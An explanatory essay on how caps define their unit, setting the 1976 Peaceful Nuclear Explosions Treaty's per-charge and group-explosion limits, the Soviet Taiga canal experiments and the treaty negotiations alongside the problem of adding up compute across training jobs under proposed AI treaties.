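# What counts as one unit under a cap: group nuclear explosions and the adding up of AI training compute

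## Why a cap needs a unit

A numerical cap forbids an activity above a stated size. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to caps on underground nuclear explosions in 1974 and 1976, and since at least 2023 writers on AI policy have drafted treaties that would cap the computation a developer may use to train a model. Every such cap has three parts: a quantity, such as the energy of an explosion or the number of arithmetic operations in a training run; a limit on that quantity; and a unit, which is what the limit applies to and might be a single explosion, a model, or everything a company does in a year. The unit comes with an aggregation rule, which determines which separate events or amounts an inspector adds together before comparing the total with the limit.

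Suppose the limit is 150 kilotons (kt) for one explosion, where a kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. A state fires two charges of 100 kt each. If the charges count as separate explosions, each is a third below the limit, but if they count as one, the total is 200 kt, a third above it.

AI training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that California and New York set the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10^26 FLOP. If a developer runs two training jobs of 6×10^25 FLOP each, each job is at 60 percent of the threshold when counted separately, but the two are at 120 percent when counted together.

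Whether to add the two jobs depends on what the cap is for. The jobs might produce two unrelated models, each trained with 6×10^25 FLOP. Or the second job might continue training the first job's model, bringing that model's total to 1.2×10^26 FLOP. A limit on each job would allow both cases, although its drafters were presumably worried about the second. A limit on each company's total would prevent the second case, but it would also forbid the first.

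### The two nuclear treaties

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It bars the United States and the Soviet Union from any underground nuclear weapon test with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kt. The limit was a real constraint, because both countries had conducted many larger tests in the previous decade, according to a May 1976 White House release, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. But Article III of the TTBT excluded explosions "for peaceful purposes" and left them to a separate agreement.

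Peaceful nuclear explosions were a serious engineering idea at the time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *PNE Treaty* gives building harbors and canals as examples. Leaving these explosions without a limit would have undone much of the TTBT, because there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a weapon and that of a peaceful device, according to the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*. A country could have fired a 500 kt charge outside its test site, called it excavation, and learned a good deal about how a 500 kt weapon performs.

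Negotiators began work on the missing agreement in Moscow on 7 October 1974 and finished after six sessions over 18 months. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) on 28 May 1976. Its protocol treats every underground nuclear explosion outside the weapon test sites as a peaceful one, subject to all the treaty's provisions. An inspector can therefore tell which treaty governs an explosion from its location, without guessing its purpose. In an agreed statement, the parties also specified that developmental testing of a nuclear explosive is not a peaceful application, so such tests must take place at the weapon test sites, under the TTBT.

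The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) repeats the 150 kt limit for individual explosions and sets a limit of 1.5 megatons (1,500 kt) on the combined yield of a "group explosion", meaning two or more explosions close together in time and distance. A group may exceed 150 kt in total only if the other country can identify each explosion in it and determine each one's yield. The two 100 kt charges in the example therefore count as separate, lawful explosions if they are far enough apart in time or distance. If they are fired together, they form a 200 kt group, which is lawful only if the measuring arrangements are in place.

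Neither country ratified either treaty for many years, though each announced in 1976 that it would observe the 150 kt limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols with stronger verification, and both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990. Neither party may leave the PNET while the TTBT remains in force. NTI reports that neither party has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since the treaties entered into force. The group rule was carefully negotiated but has no record of use while in force, so little can be claimed about how well it works in practice.

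### How compute gets into a model

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Because the weights retain the results of past training, anyone with a copy can start a new training job where the last one ended, even a year later or on another continent. Nuclear explosions have no real counterpart, since the energy of one explosion does not carry over to the next.

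A model's weights can go through several kinds of training, each of which adds to the total compute used to train them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Continued pretraining does the same with already pretrained weights, usually on new data. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses selected examples to fit the model to a task or style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up most of what developers call post-training.

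A model can also benefit from compute used on other models. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", often a larger model, and so benefits from the compute used on the teacher. Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, for instance by averaging them, and takes almost no new computation, however much went into the originals.

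For pretraining there is a standard approximation of the cost:

C = 6PD

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (here, the weights) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen while the training program calculates the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^25 FLOP, the size of each job in the example. Another 10 trillion tokens of continued pretraining would add 3×10^25 FLOP.

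The formula leaves some room for argument even before post-training is counted. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these P should be the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP using the active parameters and 6×10^25, eighteen times as much, using all of them. The lower number is the better estimate of the work done, but a treaty that said only "parameters" would not settle which count to use.

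A cap on training compute also has to specify which stages count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes the usual method as adding up pretraining and post-training only. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of the total, so it hardly mattered whether a rule counted the rest. That has been changing as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, and into teacher models and synthetic data, which the usual method leaves out.

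In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. It was unclear whether this figure covered only pretraining or all training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that it includes post-training. If a leading developer's published figure needs this clarification, a legal limit at the same number certainly does too.

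Instead of compute, a cap could limit perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity as a shared yardstick and wants developers to agree on levels that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. This avoids adding up training jobs, but the cap still depends on a unit, the token. Models cut text into tokens differently, and a model that cuts the same sentence into more tokens spreads its errors over more of them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that a naive per-token comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Pretraining loss, the same measure in another form, also does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes,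 so a developer could use reinforcement learning to keep improving a model without changing the measured number.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists further candidates, including minimum shares of a company's compute for outside customers and for published safety work. Its most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Whether or not that risk can be measured, the proposal specifies a quantity (risk), a limit (1 percent) and a unit (one company over one month).

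### Duties and prohibitions

Most compute thresholds now in law trigger obligations for developers rather than forbid training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute is presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. All of this may be expensive, but training can continue. California's law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that compute figures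 generally be used to pick out models for notification and closer scrutiny, and that the scrutiny then inform the choice of safeguards.

A threshold of this kind can tolerate a rough definition because mistakes can be corrected. If a model exceeds the EU's threshold but isn't very capable, the provider can ask the Commission to lift the classification. If a capable model falls below 10^25, the Commission can designate it anyway. But loose counting still does harm. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that technical ambiguities create loopholes, and proposes principles meant to reduce gaming without discouraging developers from work that lowers risk. These aims conflict, because a developer close to the threshold has a reason to skimp on safety training if every operation counts, but if safety training is exempt, developers will start labeling much of their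 other training as safety training.

These difficulties get worse under a true cap. A developer has to know before starting whether a job is lawful, and if a regulator finds out afterwards that two jobs should have counted as one, the finished model already exists and can be copied. Developers also gain more from splitting a job, because it lets them do training that the cap would otherwise forbid, rather than just avoid paperwork.

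Some proposals would set true caps. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what DeepSeek-V3 used. It would also monitor training from 10^22 FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a week. By its count, between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these models, and nobody can recall them, so the proposal would separately ban post-training such models with more than 10^23 FLOP.

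That limit shows how much a prohibition depends on its unit. Suppose a laboratory takes an openly released model, post-trains it with 6×10^22 FLOP and publishes the result. A stranger in another country downloads the new weights and adds another 6×10^22. Neither has used 10^23 FLOP, but the weights have now received 1.2×10^23 FLOP of post-training. Whether anyone has broken the ban depends on whether the limit applies to each training job, each person or each set of weights. If it applies to each set of weights, the stranger needs a way to find out how much compute the laboratory used.

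## The Soviet canal project that required explosions in groups

The PNET has a rule for group explosions because Soviet engineers wanted to dig a canal with nuclear charges. A single buried explosion makes a round hole, so the engineers had to fire a row of charges at the same moment to make a trench.

### How a row of charges becomes a trench

A charge at a suitable depth throws out the ground above it and leaves a crater. The crater grows slowly with yield: its width and depth, and the best depth for the charge, all rise roughly with the yield to the power 1/3.4. Toman, in *Summary of Nuclear-Excavation Applications*, gives figures for hard, dry rock that come to about

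R = 46 × W^(1/3.4)

D = 27 × W^(1/3.4)

where R is the crater's radius in meters, D is its depth in meters and W is the yield in kilotons. Doubling the width therefore takes 2^3.4, or more than ten times, the yield. The rule holds up fairly well even outside dry rock. In January 1965 the Soviet Union fired a 140 kt charge called Chagan in wet siltstone in Kazakhstan, to make a reservoir. The formulas predict a crater about 390 m across and 115 m deep, and the real one was 408 m across and 100 m deep.

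To compare shots of different sizes, engineers divide the actual depth of the charge by W^(1/3.4) and call the result the scaled depth. Chagan's was 42 m, which Soviet scientists later judged a little too shallow. About 20 percent of its radioactivity escaped into the air, against 3.5 percent for a smaller shot later that year at a scaled depth of 47 m, though the wet rock at Chagan probably contributed. Burying a charge too deep spoils the crater. In October 1974, at about twice Chagan's scaled depth, a 1.7 kt charge in Siberia pushed up a dome 60 m high, which sank back to a mound 10 m above the old surface, according to Nordyke (1996), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, a history published by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. (In that case a mound was what the engineers wanted, as a dam.)

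When several charges explode together, adjacent charges both push on the ground between them. The sideways pushes largely cancel and the upward ones add, so the explosions also throw out the ridge that would otherwise remain between two craters. Charges spaced about one crater radius apart produce a uniform channel about as wide and deep as a single crater, as Nordyke reported in *Nuclear Excavation Technology*.

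Engineers could dig a larger trench with the same charges by placing them closer together and burying them deeper. Toman puts the increase in the trench's dimensions at 25 to 40 percent, which a single charge could match only with two to three times the yield. If the charges are moved closer still, the trench gradually becomes shorter and rounder until it is one crater whose size depends on the combined yield. Because the change is gradual, negotiators who needed a line between several explosions and one would have to choose it themselves.

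The engineers probably could not have avoided the problem by firing the charges one after another, because that digs a smaller trench. *Comparison of Craters from Rows of Charges Detonated Simultaneously* (Vortman 1967) reports tests at Sandia Laboratories with rows of seven 64-pound TNT charges. Some rows went off all at once, and others with the same spacing and depth went off one charge at a time. The one-at-a-time trenches were on average 83 percent as wide and 64 percent as deep, with 55 percent of the volume. Each new explosion broke out first on the side open to the existing trench and threw earth back into it, especially when the charges were close together. Spacing the charges 8 feet apart instead of 6 recovered some of the loss. The percentages may not carry over to nuclear yields, because the test charges were tiny, but the backfilling ought to happen at any scale.

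Cost also favored large charges over many small ones. Toman quotes a projected price of about $500,000 for a 200 kt explosive and $600,000 for one of 2,000 kt, so ten times the energy cost only a fifth more. The main limit on the size of a firing was the shaking of nearby cities. American planners studying a nuclear-dug replacement for the Panama Canal at first wanted a salvo (a group fired together) of 35 Mt on a route through Colombia. They cut the largest salvo to 13 Mt and the largest single charge to 3 Mt by using closer spacing and a better choice of yields. The plan still needed 115 charges in 17 salvos.

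The planners thus already used separate figures for the charge and the salvo. The height of the ground largely determined how big each charge had to be, and the distance to the nearest city limited how many could go off together.

### The plan for the Pechora and the Kama

The level of the Caspian Sea had been falling for about 35 years, partly because of the climate and partly because towns and farms were taking water from the Volga and its tributary the Kama. Several Soviet water agencies proposed replacing the lost water with water from the Pechora, which flows north to the Arctic. A 112 km canal would carry this water to the Kama, and from there it would flow down the Volga to the Caspian.

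Scientists in the Soviet program for peaceful explosions offered to dig the central 65 km, where the route crosses higher ground. According to Nordyke, they proposed several hundred nuclear charges, with up to 20 in one firing. The combined yield of a firing would be as much as 3 Mt, twice what the PNET would later allow for a group. Their preliminary estimates were that nuclear digging would reduce the canal's cost to between a third and a half of the usual figure. A 1974 American interagency report for the National Security Council put the number of explosions at about 250, with yields from 40 to 600 kt. That would mean one charge about every 260 m. At 20 charges per firing, the work would take at least 13 firings, each opening about 5 km.

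For this project, whether a yield limit applied to each charge or to the whole firing mattered about as much as the size of the limit. A firing of 20 charges with a total of 3 Mt averages 150 kt per charge, which is the TTBT's limit for one weapon test. If a 150 kt limit had applied to the whole firing, each charge could have been only 7.5 kt. Toman's formula gives a trench about 50 m deep for charges of that size, compared with 120 m for 150 kt charges. Firing the 150 kt charges separately would have met the limit but, if Vortman's results apply here, would have left a trench with not much more than half the volume of one made by firing them together.

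American officials understood that digging the canal would require group explosions. At a meeting of the Verification Panel, a US government committee on arms control, Carl Duckett told Henry Kissinger that cratering mattered to the Soviets because of the canal. He gave one yield for a single explosion and another for a salvo, both of which are still classified.

### Tel'kem, Buggy and Taiga

The Soviet experiments began on 21 October 1968 at the Semipalatinsk Test Site in Kazakhstan with Tel'kem-1, a single 0.24 kt charge fired in wet sandstone to see what one charge would do in that ground. Three weeks later came Tel'kem-2, three charges of the same size in a row. The United States had already fired a row of charges, Buggy, at the Nevada Test Site in March of that year. *Project Buggy* (Toman, 1969) describes it as the first nuclear row-excavation experiment. The Soviet Taiga test followed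 in 1971, on the route of the canal itself.

| | Buggy | Tel'kem-2 | Taiga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 March 1968 | 12 November 1968 | 23 March 1971 |
| Charges | 5 × 1.1 kt | 3 × 0.24 kt | 3 × 15 kt |
| Depth of charges | 41 m | 30 to 35 m | about 127 m |
| Spacing | 46 m | 40 m | about 165 m |
| Ground | dry basalt | wet sandstone | wet alluvium over rock |
| Trench length | 261 m | 142 m | about 700 m |
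| Trench width | 77 m | 60 to 70 m | 340 m |
| Trench depth | 20 m | 16 m | 10 to 15 m |

Buggy's channel was 10 percent narrower and 19 percent shallower than expected from an earlier shot in basalt, a difference Toman attributes mostly to the local geology. But its sides had no noticeable scalloping, so the separate craters had merged properly. Tel'kem-2 also produced a single trench. It was 20 to 30 percent narrower and about 25 percent shallower than scientists had expected from Tel'kem-1, although Nordyke finds it consistent with Buggy and an earlier Soviet crater after accounting for differences in rock. In firm ground, the method worked about as well as its designers could have hoped from so few tests.

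In the fall of 1969 GOSPLAN, the Soviet planning agency, approved going forward with the canal. The northern 30 km of the nuclear section was sandstone, siltstone and similar rock, somewhat like the ground at the test site. Most of the southern 35 km was alluvium, the loose material that rivers leave behind, and it was full of water. The engineers worried that the sides of a trench there would not hold, so they put Taiga at the southern end, about 100 km north of the town of Krasnovishersk. The alluvium there was 90 to 130 m thick, with water only 5 to 17 m below the surface, and they placed the charges roughly at its base.

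(The date of Taiga needs a word of caution. Nordyke gives 23 February 1971 in the main text but 23 March in the appendices. Mackey, Fujita and Bergman (2017), in *Improvement of GT Classification of Soviet PNEs*, also have 23 March. They found the crater on satellite images about 24 km from the coordinates in a widely used list.)

The designers had chosen a spacing that should have made the trench about 10 percent wider than a single crater. It came out almost 50 percent larger than they expected because the wet sides slumped into the middle until they sloped at only 8 to 10 degrees, leaving the trench broad and shallow. Toman's formula for dry rock would give a 15 kt crater a depth of about 60 m, several times the depth of the Taiga trench.

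This was a serious problem for a canal through high ground, which has to be deep to carry water. At a slope of 9 degrees, a cut 50 m deep needs more than 300 m of sloping bank on each side, and all of that earth has to end up outside the trench. Larger charges would have moved more earth, but they would not have made wet alluvium stand steeper. Soviet scientists stayed optimistic about the result, but Nordyke concludes that nuclear digging was probably unsuitable for the southern part of the route, which was more than half of the 65 km.

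### Fallout abroad and the end of the project

Cratering explosions have to break the surface, so some radioactive material gets out. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear explosion, peaceful or not, that causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country that fires it. The treaty sets no permitted amount. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the Senate that a country violated the treaty if enough debris was present abroad to establish that it came from a recent test in that country. By that standard, even a single charge was illegal if another country could detect its debris and trace it.

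In 1965, the United States and Japan had detected radioactivity from Chagan over Japan. When the United States complained, the Soviet government replied that the explosion had been deep underground and that the amount released was too small to have fallen outside Soviet territory. After several more exchanges, the two governments dropped the matter.

For Taiga, the weapons laboratories built charges that got most of their energy from fusion, which leaves far less long-lived radioactive material than fission does. The Russian atomic ministry later reported that its special excavation charges had a fission yield of only about 0.3 kt, but it has not given details for those used at Taiga. Nordyke estimates that the Taiga charges produced as little as a tenth of the fission debris of Chagan's charge. Eight days after the explosion, radiation up to 8 km downwind was only about twice the natural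 level. Several countries still detected the debris, and some, including the United States and Sweden, protested. The canal would have needed about 250 charges, most or all of them larger than Taiga's.

The National Security Council report predicted that fallout from the full project would be readily detectable in Japan and China, and detectable at lower levels in the United States. The 1963 treaty's test was whether debris was present abroad. Since 1969 the Soviet Union had been trying to interest Washington in changing the treaty so that an excavation would be lawful if the radiation abroad stayed below an agreed level judged safe for health. The Americans agreed on methods for predicting fallout and doses but declined to discuss changing the treaty. The two governments could not have changed it alone, because an amendment needed a majority of the parties, of which there were 104 by 1974.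 The American report called wide acceptance improbable if other countries saw the change as a private bargain between Washington and Moscow.

The Russian text of the treaty let Soviet lawyers argue for a slightly looser limit, because it uses the word for radioactive "fallout" where the English uses "debris". On that reading, the treaty might allow gas to drift across a border but not particles that settled on the ground. Nordyke doubts that even this reading would have allowed a project as large as the canal.

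The plan faded slowly. In 1974 American officials were unsure whether more tests were coming. Duckett thought the Soviet cratering experiments had ended by mid-1972, while the interagency report cited signs of further canal tests in 1974 or 1975. The Soviets fired two more small excavation shots in late 1974, both to build dams, but no further row of charges. In January 1975 Soviet scientists presented the Taiga results at an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in Vienna and repeated that they intended to go ahead, and Soviet negotiators kept citing the canal in the PNET talks. Yet Nordyke writes that interest in it had waned by the time the treaty was signed in May 1976.

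Opposition to moving the water at all finally stopped the canal. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Soviet academics and officials began to object to the government's large river diversions, mainly because taking so much water from the Arctic might affect the environment and the climate. By the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned these plans, including any nuclear digging for the canal. The Taiga crater is now a lake, with a restricted zone extending 200 to 300 m around it.

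## How the negotiators arrived at two limits

The United States and the Soviet Union began their talks with different units in mind. In early 1975 the Americans wanted to limit the total yield of a salvo of excavation charges and had no figure for a limit on each charge. The Soviets would accept a limit on each charge but not on the salvo. Over the following year the Americans raised their limit on the salvo, and in return the Soviets accepted a much lower limit on each charge.

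### The gap in the 1974 treaty

At the Moscow summit in mid-1974, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that peaceful explosions were a loophole in the weapon-test treaty they were finishing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger did not mind if a peaceful explosion below 150 kt doubled as a weapon test, but he thought a larger one could be a way around the treaty. He wanted either a moratorium on the larger peaceful explosions until the two countries had rules for them, or a delay in putting the weapon-test treaty into effect. Gromyko objected that the Americans could then stop the Soviet program by dragging out the talks. Kissinger also suggested that each country supply the devices for the other's projects, and said he was serious. In the end the treaty only promised a second agreement on peaceful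 explosions, but Kissinger made clear that the United States would not ratify the treaty without that agreement.

The 150 kt figure was a compromise. Roland Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet delegate, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that Soviet agencies had wanted a graded quota, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kt, and so on for smaller yields. The delegation set this aside, partly because verifying it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. A former Kissinger deputy later told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600 kt, that Kissinger and Gromyko had agreed on 200 kt, and that Nixon then insisted on 150 kt. Timerbaev was not present but thinks the story is fairly reliable.

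Kissinger also told Gromyko that, by American estimates, four Soviet peaceful explosions had exceeded 150 kt in the previous three years. Timerbaev puts the largest at 80 to 140 kt. If he is right, the American estimates were too high. That would not be surprising, since Kissinger said that yield estimates could vary by a factor of two or three away from the test sites, where the Americans lacked geological data.

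### A limit on the salvo or on the charge

In the first round, in October and November 1974, the Soviet delegation wanted no limit on the size or number of peaceful explosions. But its members said, without committing themselves, that groups totaling less than 1,000 kt would meet most excavation needs and that few single explosions would have to exceed 150 kt. In its summary, the State Department's *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the US embassy raised the possibility that Moscow would settle for a quota of single explosions above 150 kt.

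The Americans wanted separate rules for excavation and for contained explosions, which stay underground and can, for example, make a cavern for storing gas. They proposed a limit of 100 kt for contained explosions. For excavation, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 287* (1975) instructed them to offer 500 kt for a salvo and leave the limit for each charge to be agreed. They also wanted to limit each charge's fission energy, at first to 0.5 kt and later to 0.2 kt. They hoped this would distinguish excavation charges from weapons, so that a large charge could be lawful without making large weapon tests possible.

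In the second round, from February to March 1975, the Soviets proposed a limit of 500 kt for each excavation charge, with a small number of even larger ones, and no limit on the salvo. A single Soviet charge could have been as large as an entire American salvo. For contained explosions, the Soviets suggested 150 kt. According to the State Department's *Telegram 77350 From the Department of State* (1975), they also proposed that a group could exceed the limit for a single explosion if its layout allowed the other side to distinguish each explosion and measure its yield. The Americans agreed to consider this provision, which later became part of the treaty. In these documents, the condition first appears in a Soviet request to fire larger groups, although it looks like an American safeguard.

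The positions on excavation then moved as follows:

| | US: each charge | US: group | Soviet: each charge | Soviet: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one, late 1974 | no proposal | no proposal | no limit | no limit |
| Round two, early 1975 | to be agreed | 500 kt | 500 kt, a few larger | no limit |
| By September 1975 | 150 kt | 1,000 kt | 150 kt, a "limited number" larger | 2,000 kt |
| Early March 1976 | 150 kt | 1,000 kt | 150 kt | 2,000 kt |
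| Treaty | 150 kt | 1,500 kt | 150 kt | 1,500 kt |

### The trade

Before the third round opened in June 1975, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* described two possible agreements. In one, the Soviets would accept all the American conditions on large excavation charges, including the fission limit. In the other, the Soviets would accept a 150 kt limit on every charge, and the United States would allow salvos totaling 500 kt or even 1 Mt, drop the fission limit and ask for less inspection.

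Iklé clearly preferred the second, simpler agreement. To check a fission limit, American observers would have to collect radioactive samples at excavation sites. The United States would probably regard the same explosions as violations of the 1963 treaty on fallout, so it would be taking part in a breach of one treaty to verify another. A legal distinction between excavation charges and weapons would also help other countries argue that their own nuclear explosives were peaceful. If the two governments later lowered the limit on weapon tests, a separate rule for excavation would become a larger loophole. Iklé expected the Soviets to prefer the simpler agreement too, because it would bring fewer American observers near their devices.

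In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1975) asked President Ford to approve a bargain with Moscow. The delegation would keep proposing a limit of 500 kt on a salvo, while a private note would offer Moscow 1 Mt per salvo in exchange for a limit of 150 kt on each charge. The Soviets had said they needed charges of several hundred kilotons, preferably 500, for the canal. If they insisted, Kissinger was willing to go to 250 kt per charge, with stricter checks. Ford approved the exchange in principle, but the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 297* (1975) barred the delegation from mentioning it in Moscow until Washington gave permission.

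For canal builders, a higher limit on the salvo was worth having. By Toman's figures, placing charges closer together and deeper can enlarge a trench as much as doubling or tripling the yield of each charge. A row of 150 kt charges might therefore do the work of charges of 300 to 450 kt, provided that enough of them could go off at once. (The delegation was also told to propose that any two charges in an excavation salvo be farther apart than the depth of the deeper one. The rows at Tel'kem and Taiga would have met that rule, but it would probably have ruled out much of this gain.)

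The Soviets accepted the basic approach in July 1975, with two reservations. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the Soviets wanted a limited number of excavation charges above 150 kt and a group limit of 2 Mt. In September the American delegation could present its offer openly. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 304*, Kissinger (1975) gave the delegation three arguments: excavation and contained explosions would no longer need separate rules, nobody would have to measure fission, and the public would more readily accept a treaty with the same limit as the treaty on weapon tests.

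The United States may not have given much away here. The same instructions told the delegation to say that, according to American studies, major excavation projects did not appear possible without violating the 1963 treaty. On the day of the signing, Robert Buchheim, the deputy head of the delegation, was asked about digging canals through rock. He said that as far as the Americans knew, it was not possible under the agreement, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Fred Ikle* (1976). If he was right, the higher limit mostly gave the Soviets room for canal salvos that the 1963 treaty already forbade. The drawback for the Americans was that larger groups, of either kind, would be harder to check.

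### The dispute over exceptions

By the end of the fourth round on 31 October 1975, the Soviets had reduced their request for larger charges to three a year. They suggested that a joint commission work out the verification for each one. *Memorandum From John Marcum of the National Security Council Staff* points out that this would effectively give the United States a veto, since it could refuse any arrangement it found inadequate.

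Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation, had meanwhile weakened his own side's case in a private conversation in London. He told John Kelly, an American official, that the entire canal could be dug within the 150 kt limit and that the Soviets would need no exceptions for at least three years. This is hard to reconcile with the American estimate of 1974, which said the plan included charges of up to 600 kt. By Toman's formula, a 150 kt crater is about a third smaller in width and depth than a 600 kt one. The declassified papers do not explain the difference, but the engineers may have decided to place the charges closer together, or the estimate may have been wrong.

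Marcum thought the Soviets might now drop the exceptions. If they did not, he saw a possible compromise that would allow no exceptions for five years, and larger explosions after that only if the joint commission agreed that they were needed and on how to check them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency would have some concerns, but he expected the other agencies to accept it.

By early March 1976 the compromise was unnecessary, because the Soviets had accepted 150 kt for every explosion. Scowcroft (1976), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, called this a major concession that in effect changed the ground rules of the talks, but he did not say why the Soviets had made it. Morokhov's remark suggests that the engineers no longer had an urgent use for larger charges, and Gromyko had told Kissinger in 1974 that the matter was one of principle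 for Moscow. The one salvo that Scowcroft described as ready on the canal route had four charges totalling less than 100 kt, so it needed no exception.

The Soviets did keep a mention of individual explosions above 150 kt in Article III(3) of the treaty, which leaves the question for the parties to consider later. This gave neither country a right to carry one out. American officials stressed in a briefing paper for NATO allies, *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, that the treaty prohibited such explosions and that the parties would have to amend it to allow them.

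### From 1 Mt to 1.5 Mt

The two sides still had to agree on the limit for the group, with the Americans at 1,000 kt and the Soviets at 2,000. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran the US weapons laboratories, first concluded that the United States could accept 2,000. It later recommended 1,500, and the other agencies agreed. The Defense Department said 1,500 was the most it could accept and wanted to offer 1,250 first.

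Scowcroft's argument for going straight to 1,500 was largely diplomatic. The Soviet negotiators had given up their exceptions and badly needed a "tangible US concession" to report to Moscow, and he thought this was the only one that senior officials there would readily understand. It would also make it easier for the Soviets to accept that the Americans had to reopen a rule for placing the yield-measuring cables, which the American delegation had provisionally agreed to but ERDA had found fault with. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 321* (1976) allowed the delegation to go above 1,000 kt, though never above 1,500, only if the Soviets would negotiate a better rule for the cables.

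Even then, agreement did not look close. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a memorandum of 25 March in which Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a senior adviser to Kissinger, said he had told a Soviet diplomat that the talks were "going nowhere fast". The talks ended successfully on 8 April.

No declassified document explains why the figure is exactly 1.5 Mt. It is halfway between the two positions and ten times the limit for one explosion, and either fact may have made it attractive. There may also have been a technical argument. Scowcroft wrote that, for a given uncertainty in measurement, a larger salvo could hide a larger secret explosion, but the next nine lines of his memorandum are still classified. ERDA's move from 2,000 to 1,500 kilotons is also unexplained. Scowcroft mentions "extensive lobbying" among the agencies before they reached their near consensus.

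### How the two limits work together

Article III(2), as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, prohibits any explosion above 150 kt, whether or not it belongs to a group. If the yields in a group add up to 150 kt or less, no further condition applies. If the total is above 150 kt but no more than 1.5 Mt, the group is allowed only if the other country can identify each explosion and determine its yield. A group with a total above 1.5 Mt is prohibited even if the other country can do both.

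Ten charges of 150 kt therefore just fit within the group limit, if the other country can measure each one, but eleven exceed it, although each is within its own limit. Nine charges of 50 kt and one of 200 kt add up to only 650 kt, but the group is unlawful because the 200 kt charge exceeds the limit for a single charge. Four charges of 30 kt are lawful even if nobody measures their separate yields.

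The limit on each explosion is meant to remove any weapons benefit. Iklé told reporters at the signing that a country has no incentive to disguise a weapon test as engineering if it can test the same yield openly at its test site. The State Department told U.S. allies that the two delegations had tried hard to find a way to permit larger single explosions without such a benefit, but had not found one.

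The rules for groups deal with concealment. Distant seismometers register a group's total yield but cannot reliably separate its parts, so a lawful group of ten 100 kt charges could look the same as a single 1 Mt explosion. Measuring each declared charge at the site solves that problem but does not rule out an undeclared charge buried nearby, whose shock might disappear into the total. Hiding 150 kt in a 1 Mt group would require the other side's estimate of the total to be off by 15 percent. An error of 10 percent would be enough in a 1.5 Mt group, and 7.5 percent in a 2 Mt group. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought the risk of a hidden shot above the threshold began to appear as groups grew beyond 1 Mt, so by accepting a 1.5 Mt limit the Americans took on some of the risk their own staff had warned about.

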